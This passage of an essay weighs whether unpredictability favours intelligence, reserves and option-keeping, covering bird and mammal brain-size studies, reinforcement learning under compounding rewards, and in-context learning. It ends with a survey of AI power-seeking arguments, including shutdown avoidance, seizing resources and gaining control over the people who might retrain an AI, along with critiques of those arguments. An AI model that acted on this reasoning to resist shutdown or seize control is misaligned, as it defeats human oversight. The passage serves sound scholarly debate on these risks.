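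Cause and effect are also hard to separate for longevity. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* reports that parrots with larger brains live longer, as expected if intelligence protects them from danger. But a long life also gives an animal more time to benefit from a brain that is slow to grow, so longevity could have favored large brains instead.

### Two ways to survive the winter

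Grouse have some of the smallest brains of any birds relative to their body size, yet they live through some of the harshest winters on earth. In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) investigated whether such species were exceptions to the rule that birds in variable habitats have larger brains. They divided the world into six climate zones and compared the relative brain sizes of the species in each zone with random samples from the full set of 1,280 non-migratory species.

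In most of the world, species with medium relative brain sizes were the most common. In the zones with the coldest and most variable temperatures, large-brained and small-brained species were both more common than expected, and medium-brained species were almost absent. The 623 migratory species did not show this split, which suggests that it depends on spending the winter in these zones.

The small-brained residents survive in other ways. Many eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are available all winter but need a large gut to digest. They have large bodies, which hold heat well and can store more fat, and they produce many young, so their populations recover quickly after a bad winter. Large-brained birds need richer food and raise fewer young. They can survive the winter by hiding food, watching other birds or switching between ways of feeding.

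Fristoe and Botero suggest that a medium-sized brain is too small to solve the problems of winter but uses too much energy to allow the other strategy. If they are right, brain size in these habitats resembles Levins's severe trade-offs, where intermediate types do poorly. A variable environment could then select for intelligence in some lineages and against it in others.

### When a large brain is too expensive

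The expensive-brain hypothesis explains why variability might limit intelligence. According to the hypothesis, a lineage can evolve a larger brain only by taking in more energy or by using less for something else, such as growth or reproduction. An adult human's brain is about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 to 25 percent of the body's energy at rest.

The brain's energy supply also has to be constant. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, explain that interruptions can cause brain damage and body fat can supply only about 60 to 70 percent of the energy the brain needs. They cite a comparison of 1,104 mammal species in which hibernators had smaller brains than their non-hibernating relatives. Extinct dwarf hippos and cave goats also evolved smaller brains on islands where they could not escape occasional famines. Islands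 may therefore favor larger brains in birds that can still find food, but smaller brains in mammals that can't.

Some shrews have smaller brains in winter. In *Captivity alters behaviour but not seasonal brain size change* (2025), wild common shrews had an average brain volume of 224 cubic millimeters in summer and 207 in winter, a difference of about 7.5 percent. Captive shrews had nearly the same reduction.

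Janneke van Woerden and colleagues separated the drawbacks of a large brain from its benefits in three studies of primates between 2010 and 2014. They distinguished environmental seasonality, which is how much plant growth varies over a year, from experienced seasonality, which is how much an animal's own energy intake varies. The difference between the two is the animal's buffer. If food in a forest varies by 50 percent but a monkey's intake varies by only 20 percent, its buffer is 30 percentage points.

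The expensive-brain hypothesis predicts smaller brains in species whose food intake varies more, and the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts larger brains in species that better buffer their intake against seasonal changes in food supply. Graber, van Schaik and Isler (2016) summarize the primate results in *Seasonality and Brain Size* and add their own from 29 carnivores and 12 rodents. They used diet to estimate the seasonality these animals experienced.

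| Animals | Smaller brains where intake varies more | Larger brains with larger buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia | Yes | Yes |
| Monkeys of the Americas | Yes | Yes |
| Lemurs, lorises and their relatives | Yes | No |
| Carnivores and rodents | Yes (p = 0.018) | No (p = 0.761) |

In these data, steadier food intake is associated with larger brains in every group, but cognitive buffering appears only in monkeys and apes. Lemurs and their relatives survive lean seasons in other ways, including storing fat and hibernating.

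The two tests overlap because the buffer is calculated by subtracting experienced seasonality from habitat seasonality. If large-brained species have steadier diets, they will tend to have larger buffers even if brain size is unrelated to habitat seasonality. The correlation can't show whether intelligence kept their food supply steady or a steady supply allowed them to evolve larger brains.

These opposing effects may explain why habitat alone predicts so little about brain size in primates. *Hominin geographical range dynamics and relative brain size* (2015) found no correlation between relative brain size and the seasonality of species' habitats, across all primates or within the main groups. The researchers concluded that living primates are not a good model for how early humans spread into new regions.

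Isler and van Schaik propose in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that intelligence may be useful to nearly every primate. If so, differences in brain size would mostly reflect which species can get enough energy to support a large brain. Habitat variability could then be neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence to evolve.

### Brains or fat

In 2011 Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler looked for what mammals give up to support larger brains. They analyzed 191 samples from 100 mammals, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*. Mammals with larger brains had less fat, and Navarrete told Live Science that the two are "usually" mutually exclusive. Potts (2011), in *Big brains explained*, notes that the results pointed to this trade-off between brains and fat instead of the older hypothesis that human ancestors could support larger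 brains because their guts became smaller.

Heldstab and colleagues interpret fat and intelligence as alternative ways to avoid starvation. Suppose a lean season leaves an animal 100 units of energy short. It could store 100 units of fat, or it could have a larger brain that helps it find 60 extra units of food but uses 10 of them, leaving only 50 units to store. Fat and intelligence are substitutes in the economic sense, because more of one reduces the need for the other. Fat can also make a large brain less useful, because an animal slowed by its weight may find it harder to act on what it knows.

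Later evidence supports the trade-off, but only in tree-dwelling mammals. In a comparison of 120 mammal species, those that lived mainly in trees had smaller brains if their weight changed more over the year, a sign of reliance on stored fat. Species that lived mainly on the ground showed no significant relationship. Climbing with extra weight takes more energy than walking with it, so fat may be a greater burden in the trees.

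This weakens the link between flexibility and reserves in Premise 2. If an animal can find new food when its usual supply fails, it has less need for body fat as insurance, and selection may favor a smaller reserve. But the evidence comes from comparisons between species, so it doesn't show that an individual becomes leaner by becoming more intelligent. Diet or way of life could also affect both intelligence and body fat.

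Hidden food is an exception to this pattern. An animal benefits from a hoard only if it can find the food again, so hoarding and spatial memory support each other.

Humans have both an extremely large brain and a lot of body fat. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that we can support both because walking on two legs uses little energy and because hunting and gathering brought in unusually large amounts of food.

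## Does training under unpredictability work like selection?

Natural selection produced every biological response described so far, from dormant seeds to large brains. AI systems get their behavior from training, so the argument also needs Premise 3, that training resembles selection in the relevant respects. Bet-hedging evolves because lineages grow by multiplication, so there is no obvious reason to expect it from a procedure without multiplicative growth. Insurance and plasticity can raise an individual's average success, so the argument for them requires much less resemblance between training and selection.

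### How training changes a model

Reinforcement learning runs in episodes, each one attempt at a task. After a batch of episodes, the procedure adjusts the agent's parameters so that actions from episodes with above-average rewards become more likely and actions from the other episodes become less likely. If four attempts at a puzzle earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Over many batches, these adjustments tend to raise expected return, the average total reward per episode.

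Language models usually go through next-token training first. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It maximizes the average logarithm of that probability.

Both procedures usually shape a single set of parameters. The same model plays every episode in a batch, which may contain hundreds, so the episodes resemble individuals in one generation that share a genotype, and their successes add up. But a bad year leaves a lineage with fewer parents for the next, whereas a bad batch normally doesn't make the next batch smaller.

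Suppose 999 episodes earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0. The average reward is 0.999, and training continues from nearly the same parameters. But a lineage that replaces itself exactly for 999 generations and then leaves no offspring is extinct.

Meta-learning comes closer to evolution. An inner loop adapts an agent to one environment, while an outer loop uses many environments to tune how the agent learns. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier compare the inner loop to development and the outer loop to evolution, and some researchers run the outer loop with an evolutionary algorithm. But they note that the field has focused on continuously adapting a single learning mechanism, without the speciation and extinction found in nature. Developers also choose among finished models, and one that fails badly may have no successors. This is selection in a fuller sense, though it acts on far fewer candidates.

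### Wet years and dry years as a training problem

The annual plants from the bet-hedging example show what the difference does. Suppose a learner has to grow as either a dry-year or a wet-year plant in each episode, without knowing the weather, and its reward equals the plant's fitness. If it chooses the dry-year type with probability q, its expected reward is

0.79q + 0.80(1 − q) = 0.80 − 0.01q

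The reward falls as q rises, so training pushes q toward zero and the learner becomes a wet specialist. If the generalist were also available, it would rank last with its steady 0.785. The formula doesn't include the size of the swings between good and bad years, so a more variable climate with the same averages would lead to the same choice.

Now suppose that rewards multiply from year to year, the learner can divide its stake between the two types, and training maximizes the long-run growth rate. The learner then does best by putting 44 percent of its stake on the dry-year type, which matches both the diversifying plant's split and Kelly's rule for gamblers.

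If the learner has to put its whole stake on one type each year, choosing at random in the same proportions gives a growth factor of only 0.769, and the generalist is the best choice. Diversifying works for a plant genotype because many carriers face the same year and the survivors make up for those that die, but a lone agent that randomizes has no siblings to make up for its losses.

| What training maximizes | What the learner becomes | Score |
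|---|---|---|
| Average reward per episode | Wet specialist | 0.80 |
| Compounding growth, with a divisible stake | Diversifier | 0.795 |
| Compounding growth, with the whole stake on one type | Generalist | 0.785 |

### Insurance without bet-hedging

If a simulated winter bird earned 1 point for surviving the night, it would average 0.88 points with 12 units of stored fat and 0.46 with 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning should therefore favor the larger store, even without compounding.

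Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) describe a delivery robot in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. Each delivery earns 100 points, minus 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1 percent of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

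They use the example to warn against relying on expected values, but the problem is mainly the short horizon. Always taking the direct route has the higher expected total over an episode of 22 trips. From 23 trips on, the safe route has the higher expected total, because a destroyed robot loses all its later deliveries. An agent trained on plain expected return therefore learns caution if the episodes are long enough. This caution is insurance, since the careful robot also has a higher total on average.

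The horizon can also lead the robot to take more risks. If the robot had information about when the episode would end, its best policy would be to take the safe route until the last 11 trips and then switch to the direct one, because it would have few trips left to lose. Developers often discount later rewards, which has a similar effect. If each trip counts for less than about 92 percent as much as the one before, the direct route is better from the start.

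### When rewards compound

Rewards compound in some tasks, as when an agent invests its own winnings. Baumann and colleagues describe a game in which an agent repeatedly stakes a share of its wealth on a fair coin. It gains 50 percent of the stake on heads and loses 40 percent on tails. If the agent stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5 percent per toss. But one head and one tail multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in a typical run its wealth shrinks by about 5 percent per toss.

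Baumann and colleagues call such rewards non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many agents differs from what one agent experiences over a long time. In a simulation in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), every agent had less after 1,000 tosses than it started with. Wealth grows fastest, by about 0.6 percent per toss, when an agent stakes a quarter of it each time. Staking more than half leads to long-run losses.

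The researchers then trained an agent on the game with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The agent became somewhat more cautious than one that stakes everything, but its wealth still shrank. Staking everything still gives the highest expected final wealth, so compounding rewards alone do not make a standard learner hedge. Training also has to maximize something other than expected final wealth.

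Baumann and colleagues review three remedies. One estimates from data how rewards build on earlier rewards, uses that estimate to transform wealth, and trains the agent on the transformed values, much as Kelly's rule uses the logarithm of wealth. With this change, the agent learned a winning policy using the same learning method.

Another remedy is to add long-run growth directly to the objective. In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) combined expected reward with an estimate based on the geometric mean, and tested different weights for the two on a simulated spacecraft landing and a pole balanced on a cart. Most weights raised the median reward in both tasks. The mean reward also rose, so the agents did not make the sacrifice in mean reward that defines bet-hedging. Rewards in the pole task add up from step to step instead of compounding, so a better response to compounding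 probably doesn't explain the improvement there.

The remaining remedy keeps the usual rewards but makes the agent face the same gamble repeatedly within each training episode. Agents trained this way become more cautious, partly because training estimates the average reward from a limited sample of episodes. After 100 tosses, an agent that stakes everything each time has an expected wealth of about 131 times its starting amount, but only a 14 percent chance of being ahead. More than half of that expected wealth comes from episodes with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 60,000 episodes. A learner that samples a few thousand episodes will probably never see one. It may then become more cautious than its stated objective warrants, and training on far more episodes could make it bolder.

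A developer can also penalize risk without compounding. Suppose an agent's score is its average reward minus c times the variance of its reward. The wet specialist then scores 0.80 − 0.04c and the generalist scores 0.785, so the generalist scores higher when c is above 0.375. This penalty produces a conservative hedge. It does not help a lone agent that randomizes, because that agent's reward remains just as variable.

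The wealth that an agent doesn't stake is the closest thing to a reserve in these experiments. Under the best strategy, an agent always holds back three quarters of its wealth, so the reserve grows as the agent gets richer. Unlike a bird's fat, this reserve has no fixed target, because the possible loss grows with the stake. The published results mostly show the agents' final wealth rather than how much they held back.

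### Prediction as a form of hedging

Next-token training is mathematically closer to bet-hedging. It maximizes the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens, which is the same as maximizing their geometric mean. Suppose a phrase is followed by "wet" 56 percent of the time and "dry" 44 percent of the time. A learner rewarded for each correct guess should always guess "wet", but a model trained on the logarithm scores best by giving "wet" a probability of 0.56 and "dry" 0.44. If it gave "dry" a probability of zero, a single occurrence of "dry" would make its score infinitely bad, much as one year without survivors ends a lineage.

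A language model therefore spreads its predictions as a diversifying plant spreads its offspring. But the model doesn't use up anything it could have stored, and a bad prediction doesn't reduce its ability to make the next one. The similarity is mathematical, and it gives no reason to expect a model to save money or computing power.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks that a model either passes or fails. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average probability of success across problems, while the new method maximizes an approximation of the average log probability. Raising success on a hard problem from 1 to 2 percent then counts as much as raising it on an easier one from 50 to 100 percent, because both double the probability. Under the standard objective, the second change counts 50 times as much. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*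 (2026), a follow-up, describes the method as giving more weight to inputs on which success is rare.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models on a million computer-generated mazes and tested them on 256 new ones. After standard training, a model did hardly better with many attempts at a maze than with one, which means it solved some mazes almost every time and others almost never. After training with the logarithmic method, further attempts helped much more. One standard method did worse with 128 training attempts per maze than the logarithmic method did with 4.

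This supports the idea that using a different average can change what training produces. The logarithm discourages a model from abandoning hard problems, just as the geometric mean penalizes a genotype that fails in some years. But these models could see which maze they were in, whereas the plants had to specialize or hedge without knowing which conditions they would face. The researchers measured success and the value of repeated attempts, but gave the models nothing to hold in reserve.

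### Prompt or weights

The clearest parallel between training and selection concerns plasticity. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, can use examples in its prompt without changing its parameters, or weights. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) compare this in-context learning to plasticity, and the slow storage of information in the weights to genetic evolution. They tested whether the conditions that favor plasticity in organisms also make a model depend on its prompt.

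They varied two things: how long the correct answers stayed the same during training (environmental stability), and how well the prompt indicated the correct answer (cue reliability). In one task, the model saw 10 points from a wave and had to predict another. Its height and horizontal position changed from one training step to the next according to

θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ̃ₜ

where θₜ stands for the wave's current settings and θ̃ₜ for a fresh random draw. At α = 0 every step brought an unrelated wave, and at α = 1 the wave never changed. The researchers made the cue less reliable by adding random noise to the 10 points.

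The other task used images of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each character had a hidden label, 0 or 1, which could flip between training steps. The prompt contained two labeled characters, one of which matched the character in the question. The label shown for the matching character was correct with a probability that ranged from 0.5, which made it useless, to 1. The model could copy that label or rely on what its weights had stored about the character.

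To find out which it was doing, Ku and colleagues gave the trained models prompts that conflicted with the current training environment. They then calculated

S = error against the weights' answer / (error against the prompt's answer + error against the weights' answer)

The weights' answer is the one that was correct in the current training environment. S was close to 1 if a model followed the prompt, because its error against the prompt's answer was then small, and close to 0 if it ignored the prompt. For example, errors of 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the weights' answer give S = 0.9.

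The researchers trained small four-layer transformers for 50,000 steps under 273 combinations of settings, with three runs per combination. The results largely matched the biological theory. Models relied on their weights when conditions were stable, and on the prompt when conditions were volatile and cues were reliable. The shift toward weights was especially sharp as change stopped altogether. In the character task, cue reliability mattered most across a wide range of unstable conditions.

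In the wave task, raising α makes the waves more alike as well as slower to change. At α = 0.8, their height and position spread only about a third as widely around the average as at α = 0, so some of the greater reliance on weights may reflect more similar tasks rather than slower change. The character task avoids this problem because each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 however often it flips.

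When the prompt in the character task was always right, models kept relying on it even if the labels never changed. Organisms in a stable environment, by contrast, tend to lose plasticity that lowers their fitness. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the prompt may have almost no downside for a transformer, or that storing 1,623 labels in its weights may be too hard to learn. A model that copies an always-correct prompt already makes almost no errors, so training puts little pressure on it to change methods.

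When cues were imperfect and labels were stable, models often used the prompt early in training and shifted to their weights later, much as genetic assimilation fixed a trait in Waddington's flies. In the wave task with α = 0.8 and reliable cues, models instead stored a rough wave in their weights first and learned to use the prompt later.

Ku and colleagues explain the order by how hard each method is to learn, measured as a model's total error during training. Matching a character to one in the prompt was easier than memorizing all the labels, but storing one typical wave was easier than learning to fit a new wave from 10 points. They tested this explanation by changing the number of characters. In a fairly stable environment with good cues, models trained on 1,623 characters relied on the prompt from early on, while those trained on 100 first relied on their weights and later switched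 to the prompt.

The experiments substantially support Premise 3 for plasticity. The training procedure only reduced average error and had no lineages that could die out, yet it responded to stability and cues much as selection does. Ku and colleagues claim only that the two processes function similarly, not that they share a mechanism, and their tasks are far simpler than the text on which developers train language models. Relying on a prompt is also very different from stockpiling resources or keeping options open.

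### Agents that do not learn

Earlier simulations had found that training can produce agents that ignore experience. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) had neural networks with memory choose between two slot-machine arms. One always paid 0. The other paid random amounts around an average that stayed fixed for an agent's lifetime but changed between lifetimes. Its payoffs averaged −1 across all lifetimes, so trying it was usually a loss.

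Suppose the uncertain arm's average varies between lifetimes with a standard deviation of 1, and one pull reveals it exactly. Trying the arm once loses 1 point on average. The agent then gains about 0.083 points for each remaining pull, because it can use the arm in the rare lifetimes when it is the better choice. Exploration is therefore worthwhile only if the agent lives for at least 14 pulls. If rewards are noisy, the agent needs more pulls to learn the arm's average, so it must live longer for exploration to be worthwhile.

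The trained networks followed this logic. When payoffs were too noisy or lifetimes too short, they always chose the safe arm, even in lifetimes when the other arm would have been better. They also stopped exploring when the uncertain arm was almost never worth choosing. Near the boundary, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks under the same conditions, varying only their random starting points. Some learned to explore and others never did.

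They found similar behavior in a small grid world with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, while the larger ones moved between lifetimes. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked repeatedly to the small reward. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest also searched for the largest. Agents did worse when their lifetime in testing differed from the one in training.

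This agrees with the biological conditions for learning, and it weakens a simple version of the argument about AI. More randomness in training can make an agent more rigid if the randomness hides the pattern the agent would need to learn.

### Breadth in a stable world

Training also usually lacks evolution's competition within separate habitats. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022), in *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability*, studied the effects of this competition in simulations based partly on hypotheses about the East African climate and human evolution. Each simulated individual inherited a preferred condition, a range of conditions it could tolerate and a mutation rate. A wider range lowered fitness at the preferred condition. They call this range "plasticity", but the individuals did not respond to cues, so the trait is closer to generalism.

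In a stable environment with a single niche, evolution narrowed the range of conditions individuals could tolerate almost to nothing, as expected if a wider range lowers peak fitness. With many niches, broad tolerance persisted even though the climate never changed, especially in poor environments that could support few individuals. An individual that could survive in several niches had a chance to reproduce in each, which made up for its lower peak fitness.

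This happened only when individuals competed within their own niches. When the whole population competed in one pool and the fittest reproduced, breadth nearly disappeared, even with 100 niches. Breadth can therefore evolve without unpredictability over time, and whether it does can depend on who competes with whom. A standard training run has one model and one overall average, so it lacks the separate competitions that preserved breadth in these simulations. A model may still become broad, but the cause would be its varied tasks rather than separate competitions.

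### Randomized training and what researchers measure

Developers now often vary the training environment deliberately. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained language models on five games with hidden information, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. A model played each version of a game three times in a row, with the same hidden rules or settings and its earlier attempts still in its prompt. The reward was the number of successful attempts, so a model could benefit from gathering information on its first attempt.

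The researchers then tested the models on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, neither of which was in their training. An open model with 14 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and did much better than the same kind of model after ordinary reinforcement learning. Success also rose with model size. Varied training produced a general ability to learn from experience, the kind of flexibility that Premise 1 describes.

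The games had the mixture of change and regularity that favors learning in animals. Settings varied from one game to the next but stayed fixed for three attempts. A model might sacrifice an early attempt to learn more, but each attempt began from a fresh state, so it could carry nothing forward except information.

Run and Ding's survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) covers agents that have to adapt through their context while the environment changes. Old experience can then mislead an agent, as a deteriorating cue misled the animals in Botero and colleagues' simulations. Run and Ding argue that a high average reward, or success on new tasks, does not prove that an agent adapts to change. They recommend measuring how quickly it recovers after a change and how much outdated information harms it.

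None of the training studies reported here directly tested whether unpredictability makes agents build reserves or keep options open. They measured rewards, errors, exploration and success on new tasks. Most of their environments also gave agents no resource to store, so even a strong tendency to stockpile would not have shown up.

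## From keeping options open to seeking power

An agent that can plan does not need a history of unpredictable training to keep its options open, because it can work out that options are worth having. Premises 2 and 4 could therefore hold for AI systems even if training is only loosely like natural selection. The main arguments for them come from decision theory, the study of rational choice.

### What an open option is worth

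Option value is the value of postponing a choice until more information arrives. Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states. Plan A yields 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and plan B does the reverse. An agent that commits to either plan now gets 5 on average.

If the agent gives up 2 units of payoff to wait and then learns the state, it always picks the right plan and ends up with 8, but if it never learns the state, it has to guess and averages 3. Waiting for a signal that is right with probability q averages 10q − 2, which is more than the 5 it would average by guessing immediately only if q is above 0.7.

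The states need not be equally likely. If the likelier one has probability p, committing now is worth 10p, so the agent should wait only when

q > p + 0.2

where 0.2 is the price of waiting as a share of the prize. The condition for learning to evolve, r > f + c, has the same form. Like an animal that learns, an agent that waits needs a cue good enough to justify the cost.

Greater unpredictability can therefore make waiting either more or less worthwhile. If one state has a 90 percent chance, even a perfect signal isn't worth waiting for. If the chance falls to 50 percent, a perfect signal is worth waiting for, but one that is right only 60 percent of the time is not.

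Waiting also has less value if the agent can change its mind later. Suppose it could start plan A at once and switch to plan B after learning the state, but switching would reduce its payoff by 1. It would switch half the time and average 9.5, which is better than the 8 it would get by waiting.

Premise 2 groups keeping options open with holding reserves, but only keeping options open requires later information to be useful. When the world is unpredictable and offers no useful cues, reserves such as a bird's fat can still be favored as insurance, but an agent has no reason to postpone its choices.

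Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* connects options to a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good. Under the theorem, an agent that chooses whatever has the best average result for its goals never expects free information to make it worse off, because it could always ignore the information and act as it would have without it. This supports the idea that many agents would seek information, but real information is rarely free, and gathering it is different from stockpiling money or computing power.

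### Three kinds of power

The word "power" is as ambiguous as "flexibility". Levinstein and Rushing separate three meanings:

- Resource-control power is control over resources that matter to humanity, including other people's actions. The president of the United States has a great deal of it.
- Goal-robust power is being placed to reach one's own goal however circumstances turn out.
- Goal-agnostic power is being placed to reach a wide range of goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has.

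A traveler with taxi money has goal-robust power, because they can still get to the airport if the bus breaks down. The order in which they try their options also matters. Levinstein and Rushing suggest trying the train first, since that leaves the taxi as a backup, while setting off by taxi or bus rules out the train.

Unpredictability makes backups more valuable, but usually only up to a point. Suppose a traveler takes a bus to catch a flight, and the bus and each backup independently fail one time in ten. The traveler arrives 90 percent of the time with no backup, 99 percent with one and 99.9 percent with two. The second backup adds only a tenth as much as the first, so a traveler who only wants to catch the flight would have little reason to keep adding backups or to seek control of the transport services.

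What counts as goal-robust power also depends on the goal and on the agent's abilities. A car helps someone get to work on time only if they can drive. A great mathematician who wants to prove theorems would cross the street for 10 million dollars, but might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. Levinstein and Rushing imagine an AI system whose goal is to calculate the digits of π. The system might try to seize chip factories, but supporting an economy that can keep producing and improving chips might be more reliable.

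They conclude that an advanced AI system with a distant goal would probably seek goal-robust power, including its own survival until it had reached the goal. Whether it would also seek resource-control power depends on the goal and on which plans would best achieve it. They personally estimate a 25 percent probability that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

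The best reply is that much of the uncertainty facing an AI system would come from people, who might shut it down, retrain it or take away its computers. A plan that works whatever people do may have to include control over people, which would turn goal-robust power into resource-control power. Animals sometimes make their surroundings more predictable, as when they insulate a nest, and an AI system might try to do the same with human decisions. Levinstein and Rushing accept that a system could turn to aggressive measures if it saw people as a threat to its survival.

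But controlling people is only one way for a system to make their behavior less dangerous to it. It could also be useful to them or keep its agreements with them. If it depended on people for electricity and physical work, trying to take over could create more uncertainty than it removed.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known mathematical result on power-seeking concerns goal-agnostic power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues model the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

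For example, suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two places where it could stay. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, and a place in the room gets it in the other four. With nine places in the room, shutdown would be best in only one case in ten.

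Turner and colleagues use symmetry to generalize this argument. If the possibilities after one action include a relabeled copy of the possibilities after another, then each reward function that favors the smaller set has a counterpart, with some rewards swapped, that favors the larger one. Under some further conditions, the action that keeps more options open is therefore best for at least half of the ways to shuffle any given rewards among the states. They apply the result to Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it best in the long run to avoid an immediate "game over", even though most of these functions don't resemble the game's usual score.

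They also define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onward. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is the discount rate. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

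If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can choose between two permanent resting places has a power of 2/3. With n resting places, the power is n/(n + 1), or about 0.91 for 10 and 0.99 for 100. Extra options therefore soon add very little under this distribution. They would remain valuable for longer if a few states could have enormous rewards.

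None of this requires an unpredictable world. In the main example, each action always has the same result, and the uncertainty comes from an observer not knowing the agent's reward function. The theorems allow for random outcomes, but Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make the symmetry conditions harder to satisfy. The agent's patience matters more than unpredictability. If γ is zero, the agent considers only the next state, so having more options later gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

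The theorems therefore give Premise 4 some support that doesn't depend on Premise 1. They also show that an agent could keep its options open after training in a perfectly regular environment, so keeping them open would not by itself be evidence that unpredictability had shaped the agent.

The step from keeping options open to gathering resources is weaker. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, described in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), deals with resources directly. Its universe is divided into separate regions, and an agent can take resources from one region to improve another. The agent strips a region it doesn't care about whenever it can make better use of the resources elsewhere. It also strips a region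 it cares about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose from stripping it.

That model does not depend on uncertainty either. The agent takes resources to use them, and would do so even if it knew exactly what would happen. Such an agent could be very dangerous to people, but it would not be building a reserve as a bird does before a cold night.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

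An optimal policy is also very different from a trained system's behavior. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theory to a broader class of decision-makers. They speculated that different reward settings would train different goals into an agent, much as altering a person's reward circuitry might change their priorities.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár went further by considering only goals compatible with the rewards an agent received in training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argued formally that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The result matters because many goals can fit the same training rewards but favor different behavior in situations that never came up in training.

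*The Veto Variable* also reports a caution from Turner, who argues that trained policies do not optimize reward. The theorems therefore cannot settle whether today's leading AI systems treat shutdown as something to avoid, and experiments are needed to find out.

### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

Even for an ideal agent, something can be useful to have but not worth the trouble of getting. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him reach his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Having more options can also be a burden, since choosing takes longer and others may resent it.

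Gallow finds that a perfectly rational agent whose desires were drawn at random would be more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, or give it more choices later.

A game with ten prizes illustrates the last tendency. Each day the agent is offered one prize and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. As in Turner and colleagues' example, the agent knows exactly what is coming. If each prize is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, there is a 90 percent chance that it waits on the first day.

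Keeping options open can increase the danger to an agent's life. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. All else equal, an agent that has random desires and can commit itself to a plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing.

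The preference for leaving less to chance arises because a gamble's value is an average over several outcomes. If an observer knows nothing about the agent's desires, that average is likely to be middling, while a certain outcome is more likely to be the best or the worst option available. The effect can be modest: in one of Gallow's examples, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. Gallow doubts that gathering resources or improving one's own thinking generally leaves less to chance.

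A commenter on Gallow's online draft objected that his decision problems leave out actions that make later actions more effective. Suppose a robot has ten moves, and its target is equally likely to be anywhere within 100 meters to its left or right. With steps of up to 1 meter, it can reach only 10 percent of the possible targets. If it spends its first move fitting a motor that allows steps of up to 10 meters, it can reach 90 percent. Fitting the motor is a good first move for most targets, whether the robot then has to go left or right.

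Gallow replies that he is not sure how random desires would turn out in such a case. More plans would begin by gaining power, but those plans might also leave more to chance. The commenter's argument seems stronger for goals like the robot's, where a tool helps with many targets. The tool's advantage would be less certain if desires could be about any detail of the agent's history, including whether it ever fitted a motor.

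### How much power, and for which agents

Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe requires agents to seek extreme power. He writes that money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that nations can seek power without wiping out every competitor.

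Defenders can reply that the argument doesn't require every agent to be ruthless. Carlsmith's version, as Thorstad sets it out, requires only that some misaligned systems seek power over people and that the problem then grows until humanity has lost control. But this reply depends on evidence about how systems will turn out, and the fact that power is useful doesn't provide that evidence.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it is best for most shufflings of the rewards. Then either designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same, and counting them would tell us little about what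 the agent will do.

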